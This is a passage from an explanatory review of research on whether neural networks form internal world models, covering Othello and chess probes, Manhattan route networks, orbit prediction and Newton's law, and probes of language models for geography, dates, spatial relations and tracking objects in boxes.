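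Whether any of this counts against a world model depends on whether one means a model of the board's states or of the transitions between them. The evidence for states is very good. The local rules concern transitions, and there the network seems to have many particular cases where a person has one general rule. The network does represent something about change, although it could represent the result of a change without having a general rule for producing it. Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs the latest move had turned over, and editing that information altered the predictions. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could distinguish moves that were illegal because the square was occupied from those that were illegal because they trapped no discs.

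Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles with which ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions, rather than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She points out that the network couldn't easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board, whereas someone who knows the rules could play on one at once. This test would be unfair because the network has no tokens for the extra squares, but her general point is right. The untidiness of a collection of local rules hardly matters unless the rules are reliable only in the kinds of games that the network trained on.

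Children don't start with compact rules either. The four-month-olds in Spelke's experiments expected objects to be solid but not to fall. Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb, and that limits on memory and energy push them towards the abstract models. A network with 25 million adjustable numbers and only 64 squares to track is under little such pressure. Its use of local rules is therefore weak evidence against it representing the board, though it is a good reason to doubt that its knowledge would transfer. Researchers have since tested for failures of transfer directly, by adapting Othello networks to new tasks and giving chess networks adversarial sequences of moves.

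### Where a game differs from the world

Othello is close to the best case for a learner trained on text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves and the fixed rules together determine exactly one board at every step. The record of moves is complete and accurate. A story about a kitchen, by contrast, may never mention where the cup is, so a reader has to infer it from knowledge of kitchens. The Othello results show that next-token prediction can recover a hidden state when the text fully determines it, but they give much less reason to expect this when the text leaves most of the state out.

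The researchers also knew what to look for. As Kenneth Li points out in The Gradient, the board contains everything about past moves that matters for predicting the next one, and its form, 64 squares with three possible contents each, was known in advance. No one has a similar list of what to look for in the everyday world. Even in a game, a search can easily fail when the network stores the right facts under a slightly different description, as happened with "mine" and "yours". A linear probe's failure to find a fact in a large language model is therefore weak evidence that the fact isn't there.

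The network also gets far more practice than a child. Its twenty million training games contain about 1.2 billion moves, although the rules of Othello fit in a paragraph. Even with 200,000 games, the networks that Yuan and Søgaard trained from scratch predicted illegal moves between 14% and 21% of the time. A child usually learns from someone who explains the rules at a board, and makes mostly legal moves within a game or two. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody told the network the rules and the child already knows about squares, turns and colours. The gap is still large, but it is a difference in how the two learn rather than in what they end up with.

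Finally, the network captures how the squares are arranged and what each move does to them, but nothing connects it to an actual board. Training would have gone the same way if its tokens had been 60 random numbers. What it learned would fit just as well if the board were flipped along its diagonal, so that rows became columns.

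## Tests of whether a learned model holds together on new tasks

A network's model of a game may be inconsistent even when a probe can find the right board in its activations and editing those activations confirms that the network uses it. The network might treat the same position differently depending on which moves led there. Its model might also be useful only for predicting the next move, whereas a child who knows where a cup is can fetch it, hide it or guess what will happen if someone tips the table. Researchers have looked for both faults using street maps, board games and simulated planets.

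### Nearly perfect predictions without a board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to illustrate how little good predictions can prove. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test that checks one move at a time will seldom detect that a network has confused them.

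Testing longer sequences can reveal that a network fails to track states correctly. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, shows that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. A network should accept the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. If the histories end in different states, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

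The nine-month-olds who kept searching at place A for a toy hidden at place B would fail the same-state test, because their earlier success at A affected where they looked.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They used a computer to generate the routes from the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides in 2014 and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The networks never received the map and learned only to predict the next direction.

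The first training set had 2.9 million shortest routes between the taxi riders' endpoints, and the second had 31 million routes that were shortest under randomly simulated traffic. The third had 91 million random walks, in which an imaginary driver took any available street at each intersection.

By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the city's street layout. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and linear probes identified the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. On trips between new pairs of endpoints, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

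The new tests gave different results. Vafa and colleagues counted a network as accepting a continuation if it assigned every turn a probability of at least 1%. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones and having it continue from there.

| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
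|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because only about a third of trips would include a detour, given shortest routes averaging about 38 turns and a 1% chance of a detour at each turn. The network lost close to the same share of trips, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a route, whereas a taxi driver who knows the city would just take another street.

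Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even so, the map drawn from the random-walk network's routes had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the network's false map.

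The random-walk network did better than the drawing suggests. It kept producing valid routes when the researchers replaced half its turns, and 74% of its routes were valid when they replaced three-quarters. Its 50% score for treating the same place alike also comes from a strict test. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and failed the pair if even one disagreed. If those continuations averaged 50 turns, a network that was inconsistent on one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the time. But changing the 1% threshold didn't solve the problem. At one in a million, the network treated the same place alike 99% of the time but told different places apart only 11% of the time.

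The other two networks may have received some of their low scores for avoiding legal turns that lengthen a route. A network that has learned shortest routes is likely to give such turns a very low probability even if it has also learned that they are legal, and the test counts this as rejecting them. The detours are better evidence, because there the network had to continue from wherever it was.

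### Random games and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello when they tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games. The random-game network treated two sequences of moves that led to the same board alike 98% of the time, and it almost always told different boards apart. It kept playing legally when the researchers replaced half its moves. The championship network essentially never treated such sequences alike. Replacing 1% of its moves reduced its share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 5%.

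So the network that provides the best evidence for an internal board also has a consistent board, at least for predicting moves. The range of the training data seems to account for much of the difference. A network trained only on sensible moves gets little information about what follows a strange one. This is a worry for models trained on ordinary text, since people mostly write about sensible actions, while toddlers also try strange ones, such as pouring juice into a shoe, and see what happens. But a large body of text is far more varied than a list of shortest routes, so we can't tell from this comparison how big the problem is.

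Vafa and colleagues gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in the middle seat" and "B is two seats away from C" allow exactly the same arrangements, so anything that could be true after one could be true after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. A single inconsistent verdict out of five counted as failure, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The result illustrates well how a system can solve puzzles without a stable picture of the possibilities, but it is weak evidence about current models.

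### A walker on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe to test which assumptions shape how a network learns something new. The researchers fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further on a small new task, and see how it extends what it has learned to new cases. Unlike the probes in earlier experiments, this one doesn't read the network's activations.

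The simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, stays or moves right, but can't step off either end. A network trains on lists of these steps to predict the next one. Its top predictions were legal 100% of the time, but this is a very easy test, because staying is always legal and a network that always predicted "stay" would also score 100%.

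For the probe, the researchers flip a coin for each position to give it a label, 0 or 1. They show the network 100 lists of steps with the label of the position where each list ends, and then ask it to label new lists. One set of coin flips might give these labels:

| Steps | Final position | Legal next steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | left, stay, right | 1 |
| right, right | 3 | left, stay, right | 0 |
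| right, right, right, left | 3 | left, stay, right | 0 |
| right, right, right, right | 5 | left, stay | 1 |

A network that works with positions will give the second and third lists the same label, however the coin landed. One that counts steps to the right will tend to give them different labels. One that tracks only which steps are legal can't tell position 2 from position 3, so it will tend to give both the same label.

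The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compute two scores. If m(x) is the label the network gives to list x, the scores are

R = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for lists that end at the same position

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for lists that end at different positions

Both scores are needed because a network that labelled everything 0 would get a perfect R score. Coin flips give two different positions the same label half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

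The networks did well with two positions, but their scores fell as the line got longer. At five positions, a transformer (the design used in today's large language models) scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D, while an LSTM (an older design that updates a running summary at each step) scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM's design suits a task in which the position changes step by step. A transformer has to work out the position from the whole list in a fixed number of layers, as Othello-GPT does with its board. So what a network learns from prediction depends on its design as well as on the data.

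### Othello boards with the same legal moves

On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning to predict moves hadn't given the network a tendency to rely on the board position. Vafa and colleagues suspected that it had instead learned to group boards by their legal next moves. For example, Black's openings at F4 and E3 produce different boards but leave White the same three replies.

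They found evidence of this in all five network designs they tried. The transformer's D was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. In another test, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

This is only a tendency, because a network that kept only the legal moves would have a D near zero for boards with the same legal moves and would make errors in predicting later moves. The network evidently represents more of the board than it uses on a new task with 100 examples.

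Predicting the coin-flip labels may also be an unnatural task for a network that represents the board square by square. No property of the discs explains the labels, so the network has to treat each board as a whole. Vafa and colleagues also tried tasks with a pattern, and pretraining clearly helped with these. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time about which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. It also did better at comparing the top and bottom halves of the board and at counting discs along the edges. All five network designs improved with pretraining on all three tasks. These results make it hard to accept the stronger conclusion that the networks don't use the board on new tasks. They seem to use it when the task depends on particular discs, and to rely on cruder groupings when it doesn't.

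### Planets without gravity

In their best-known test, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict planets' orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict where the planets would be, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides.

A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers learned to predict each planet's next position in simulated solar systems. Its training data covered ten million systems, each with up to ten planets, whose positions made up 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

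The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They next fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

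The five formulas show that the network's predictions followed no simple law, let alone the right one. They don't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity, because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and a formula search on erratic numbers will return something different each time.

Another difficulty is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from a list of positions, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, distances and velocities, the formula search on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time, but that method had information the network couldn't have worked out. To reduce the problem, they gave the network two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained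 a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The results were still poor, so missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number labelled "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the other outcomes. Each outcome was the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't mention this. The models did this for five solar systems, and most of their predictions were poor.

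These models had surely come across Newton's law many times in their training text, and the numbers in the prompt were enough to suggest it. In the printed example, multiplying each of the first two known outcomes by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. Being able to recite a law isn't much use for answering new questions if the model doesn't apply it. However, the experiment was small, and newer models have replaced all three. It also tested whether a model would recognise an unlabelled quantity, which many people who have studied physics might not do either.

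### How the data were cut up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how the problem was set up, starting with the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and made every bin a separate token. Each token began as a random list of numbers, so the network started with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501.

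Othello-GPT had to learn the layout of 60 squares in the same way, and it succeeded. The orbit network, with 7,000 tokens per coordinate, succeeded only partly. In the trained network that Vafa's team had released, Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the token representations that best matched the true coordinates, and the match had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit became a few fuzzy clouds of points in the network's representation of space, and a network can't apply an inverse-square law if it has the distances wrong.

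To see what would help, they trained small networks on simple waves, varying the number of tokens in the vocabulary, V, and the amount of training data, D. The error in the network's map of space followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, a model with twice the vocabulary needs about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Reducing the vocabulary helped far more than making the token representations larger.

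The other solution was to drop tokens and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that the network predicted less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a network works from its own earlier predictions, which could send a planet into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the networks that used tokens, whatever the size of the training set.

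The network still hadn't learned Newton's law. When it received 100 past positions, linear probes could read the length and width of the orbit's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but could read the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. The network apparently used something like Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

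Liu and colleagues then allowed the network to see only the last two positions. The results reversed: probes read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse at about 0.9. A little physics explains why. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) / |r(t)|³ × Δt²

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to compute something like the last term, which is the gravitational pull.

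### What the reply changes

Liu and colleagues' results make it hard to use the orbit study as evidence that transformers, or learning by prediction, can't find physical laws. The same general design represented ellipses or forces depending on how the researchers presented the data. The results also suggest that one failure came partly from how the data was tokenised. That problem may matter less for words, which are separate units to begin with.

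But the people who chose the fixes already knew the answer. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because Newton's equation needs only two. Networks with longer histories made more accurate forecasts, so if the researchers had kept the network that predicted best, they would have kept Kepler's ellipses. This supports the original study's main point that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the law behind the data.

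The fix also relied on a simpler simulation, in which Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass. In the earlier study, some suns were ten times heavier than others. A planet's location and speed can be calculated from two positions, but the strength of its sun's pull cannot, so a network that saw only two positions in the original data could not work out the force. The probes show that the network represents the force, but not whether it would use that knowledge on a new task.

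Kepler's model is valid, but on Mitchell's scale it is an orrery, whereas Newton's is a causal simulator. A child doesn't have Newton's laws either, but may start out expecting objects to move along continuous paths. Liu and colleagues had to give their network a similar assumption, that nearby points in space should be treated as close to each other.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

The tests on streets and games mostly used randomly sampled histories, which can miss rare faults. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for faults deliberately. They trained 24 networks on chess games and had each play black against a program designed only to make the network break the rules. At each turn, the program tried every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

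All 24 networks broke the rules. One network, trained on ten million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. At that rate, about one game in eight would contain an illegal move. The same network failed in 97% of games against the hostile program. About half of these failures were illegal moves, and in the rest the network wrongly predicted that the game was over.

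A network trained on 16 million human games failed much less often, in just under 40% of games, when play began with openings from its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started with 30 random moves by each player instead, it failed in 86%. It had seemed more reliable partly because its moves tended to lead back to familiar positions, much as the shortest-route networks did well until someone forced them off the route.

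Some of its failures are also less serious than they sound. When white played the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability, only 3% of games ended with an illegal move, but 21% ended with the network predicting the end too early. About 70% of the human games in its training data stopped early, usually because someone resigned or the players agreed to a draw. An early end breaks the rules of chess, but it may be a fair prediction of what people do. This can't explain the failures in general, because networks trained only on games that ran to the end also predicted early endings.

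An adversarial test like this is a strict standard. A single illegal move proves that a network's rules have a gap, but not that it lacks a model of the board. No one has tested children this way, and a child who plays chess reasonably well might still miss a pinned piece in a strange position.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from their probes that the board position they could read from the activations played no causal role in most of their networks. Choosing white's moves to confuse the probe was a poor way to make the network play illegal moves. When they trained networks to report the board as well as predict moves, the reports became almost perfect, but the play was hardly more reliable. In many cases, the network made an illegal move even though the probe read the board correctly.

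The choice of layer may explain why this result seems to contradict the editing experiments, in which changing a disc or deleting a piece changed the network's moves. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move and no later layer can use the board. Li and colleagues began editing Othello-GPT's board at the fourth of its eight layers, leaving several layers to compute the legal moves.

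## Maps, dates, colours and story states inside language models

Researchers can write down the full state of a board game, but not of the world behind a newspaper. Those who study large language models therefore pick questions with known answers, such as where a city is, when someone died or which box holds a watch, and look for the answers in the models' activations.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, each with its latitude and longitude. They also listed 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 New York Times headlines with their publication dates.

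They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, using the versions that had only had pretraining. They kept the activations at the last token of the name and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. If A is a table with one row of activations for each name, and Y holds the true values, the probe is the table of weights

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

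where I is the identity matrix. The first term makes the predictions AW close to the truth. The second, whose strength λ sets, penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise many of its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark then scored the probes on names left out of that training. On the R² scale, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

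| R² of linear probe | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Probes with an extra layer of computation did little better, so the model holds the information in a simple form. Asking the model for the location before giving a place's name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the predictions worse. Predictions for New York were poor, probably because few people write about individual schools and bus depots.

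But a high score doesn't show that the model has a map. Suppose the activations record only that Lyon is in France and Osaka is in Japan. A probe could learn the average latitude of French towns from its training examples and predict it for every other French town. The probe would then contain the layout of the countries, while the model would contain only which town belongs to which country. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem themselves, and Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how serious it is by testing a program that is given each place's true country and always predicts the average position of that country's places. The program gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than every probe in the table.

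Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. They scored each prediction by the share of all predicted points that landed closer to the place's true location, so lower is better and random guessing scores 50%. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error from 7% to 16%. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 26% to 43%, which is close to guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed it (11.5% against 11.9%). The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They accept that larger groupings that cross borders might also explain the result.

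Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving entire continents out of the probes' training data, and every probe then did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, its typical error in longitude was 152 degrees. But a probe could fail this test even if the model had a good map. A probe trained without the Americas has had no examples with longitudes like Chicago's, so it has to extend a straight-line rule far beyond its data.

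### A baseline made of word counts

Writers mention Boston with New York more often than with San Diego, so statistics on which words appear together contain some geographical information. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language encodes geographical information*, showed this for the 50 largest cities in the United States, long before large language models. They used newspaper text to rate how similar the contexts of any two cities were, then had a program place similar cities close together. The cities' positions in this arrangement correlated with their real longitudes and latitudes, and were much like the positions people estimated.

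Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this line of work but thought it had covered too few cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz ran the comparison on their lists of world places and historical figures, using static word vectors instead of Llama-2's activations. Each vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near a given word. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the name. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

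Averaging word vectors gives every place called Springfield the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors with one entry for each Wikipedia article, so that places sharing a name have separate vectors. He made all the comparisons on the names that had such an entry.

| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error in place | R², year of death | Median error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
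| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

A language model has to beat the first two rows to support a claim that it has learned more than word associations. Llama-2 barely does so on dates, but it has a real lead on places, which R² understates. The article vectors match Pythia, a smaller text model, on R², yet their typical error is twice as large. This can happen because R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses can offset many precise predictions. The article vectors also have two advantages, since a language model must work out which place a name refers to, and the lists came from Wikipedia.

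These scores often depend on ordinary words that don't specify where a place is but can be used together to sort places by region. Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west had vectors closer to the names of American universities.

Barenholtz thinks most of Llama-2's lead comes from sorting places into the right country, which richer word associations could also do. Within a country, it orders places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and true latitude, against 0.06 for the averaged word vectors. But another of his results counts somewhat against his view. He took Llama-2's activations, removed everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55. When he also removed what the word vectors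 could account for, the correlation was still 0.46. So Llama-2 seems to contain some geography finer than countries, most of which is missing from simple word vectors. He found nothing comparable for dates, and every method was nearly useless at ordering people within a century.

### How counts become circles

The debate often treats word statistics and a map as alternatives, but word statistics can produce a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. Suppose that for words such as the months, the second depends only on how far apart the two are:

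Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(distance between i and j)

Here C is larger for months that are close together, so "March" turns up near "April" more than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues showed that this is roughly true of Wikipedia. They then proved that word vectors trained on such text arrange themselves in waves. For month number m, the two largest coordinates are, up to a rotation,

a cos(2πm/12) and a sin(2πm/12)

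Two coordinates place the months on a circle, with June opposite December, and the remaining coordinates are faster, smaller waves. By the same reasoning, years form an open curve and places form slow waves across a map, from which a linear probe can recover approximate coordinates. The researchers found these shapes in both word vectors and the activations of large language models. The waves may be one reason Barenholtz's probes failed on missing continents, because a straight line fitted to one part of a wave can fit the next part badly.

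Their most interesting experiment removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Many other words also vary with the season, and the order of the months can be recovered from these patterns. This is a small, provable case of what Sutskever meant by calling text a projection of the world. People write about what they do at different times of year, so a learner that only counts words still picks up the yearly cycle.

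Word vectors only record this arrangement, which would be part of a working model if a network used it to answer questions. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for single neurons that act somewhat like a probe and found several whose output correlated with latitude, longitude or date. In the smallest model, one neuron's output had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. Holding the neuron at different values changed the most likely decade for the song, film and book they show as examples.

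This is causal evidence that the model uses something like a date, but it comes from three works and one kind of question. A stricter test would check whether the same edit changes other answers that depend on the date, such as who was president when the song came out.

### Colours and directions

Colour is a good test of what a model can learn from text, because a text-only model has never seen any. It was also the property on which blind and sighted people agreed least. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues and, separately, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported that language models' representations of colour and space reflect how people perceive and think about them. Karkada and colleagues cite more recent work that found hues arranged in a wheel inside text-trained models. Their theory suggests that a model could learn this wheel the same way it learns the calendar, if people mention neighbouring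 hues together more often than distant ones. The model would then have the order of the colours, but a sighted child can also use the word "orange" to pick the right crayon out of a box.

A child's model covers fixed facts, such as seasons and hues, but also arrangements that somebody has just made, such as a cup on a table. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences that placed one of 61 objects above, below, left of, right of, in front of or behind another. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because each sentence names the relation.

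The arrangement of the six relations is more informative. If the model had an internal space with three axes, the direction for "below" should point exactly opposite to the direction for "above". In the later of the layers the researchers examined, "left" and "right" were within 15 degrees of exact opposites. "Above" and "below" were 63 degrees off, and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, about as far as two unrelated directions would be. After the researchers projected the directions onto a few main dimensions, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees. Adding "above" to "right" gave a similar result. The sum was 67 degrees from the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" before the projection and 7 degrees from it afterwards. The neat geometry therefore exists in a small part of the activations, and the full activations are much messier.

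Tehenan and colleagues also asked the model where the object was and, just before it answered, added the direction for one relation to its activations. The model gave the answer they were steering towards in every case for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of cases for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The overall rate was 74%. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it takes several tokens, but that doesn't obviously explain the result for "behind", which is one word.

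This test is also easier to pass than the one in Othello. There, changing a disc also changed which moves were legal, although the edit didn't specify those moves. Here, the researchers added a direction for "left" and the model answered "left", which could happen if the edit just made that word more likely. If the edit had moved the cup in the model's internal space, the model should also start to place the table on the cup's right. Without such a check, the result is modest evidence of a spatial model. It doesn't cover movement, because every sentence described a still scene.

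### What is in the box

Following a story means updating the scene as things happen. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models do this.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used puzzles that list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They mainly studied a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a Llama model with extra training on code. A reader who updates the scene after each instruction would know what was in every box by the end. To test whether the model did the same, they trained one set of probes to find which box each object was in, and another to find only whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

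For objects mentioned in the puzzle, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The researchers also couldn't find a box's updated contents at the instructions that changed it, and the model didn't work through the changes one at a time from layer to layer. It seems to collect the relevant objects from the earlier text all at once, only after the question names a box.

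When an object is removed from a box, the model seems to mark the object itself as removed, wherever it is, instead of recording that it has left that particular box. This shortcut always works in the original puzzles because every object is in only one place. Tang and colleagues wrote new puzzles in which it should fail and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| New puzzle | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
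|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, though the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, while another pill is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first puzzle is a little unfair, because it contains an impossible instruction and a person might reasonably wonder whether the hat was meant to go. Failing the second is a plain mistake about the world, because taking one pill out of a box doesn't make another pill vanish from a different box. Erasing the removal mark from the activations brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures on these two puzzles, so the mark was the main cause. The larger model made fewer of these errors and handled the returned peach almost perfectly.

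*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It uses short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The stories are only slightly more natural than the box puzzles, because a program built them from templates. The harder stories have more objects, places and movements.

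The researchers recruited 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When people chose between two options, their average accuracy was 79%, falling from 89% on the easiest stories to 76% on the hardest. When they had to name the place themselves, it was 75%. These averages leave out anyone who scored below 50%.

A model chose correctly if it gave a higher probability to Sophia taking the key from the right place than from a wrong one. Pythia models improved from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, and matched people at 410 million. Two models of about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard" changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just relying on an association between keys and boxes. But the small models passed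 only this probability test. When asked to name the place, models not trained to follow instructions did no better than chance.

The two findings are compatible because the tests require different things. In the stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is always the destination in the last sentence that moves the object. A model would answer every question correctly if it found that sentence after reading the question and copied the place, without ever representing the whole room. In the box puzzles, the model must instead say what a place contains, so it has to collect objects from several sentences and leave out those no longer there. Drożdż and Heilbron measured only answers, and they say their test can't identify the method behind them.

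The method also helps to explain why models beat people. A transformer keeps its activations for every earlier token, so it can look back at the exact sentence it needs without building a compact picture of the room. The people seem to have answered from memory, without the words in front of them, so they would have needed such a picture. They did worse when they had more to keep in mind, though how recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference.

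Othello-GPT did represent the whole board, but its training rewarded this because any disc can affect which moves are legal next. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on the contents of seven boxes at once, so pretraining does little to reward keeping them all up to date. Looking facts up when they are needed would work as well as tracking everything if the model always collected the right ones. The vanishing pill shows that the lookup was unreliable in these models, and that ordinary puzzles had not revealed this.

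### Text models and image models

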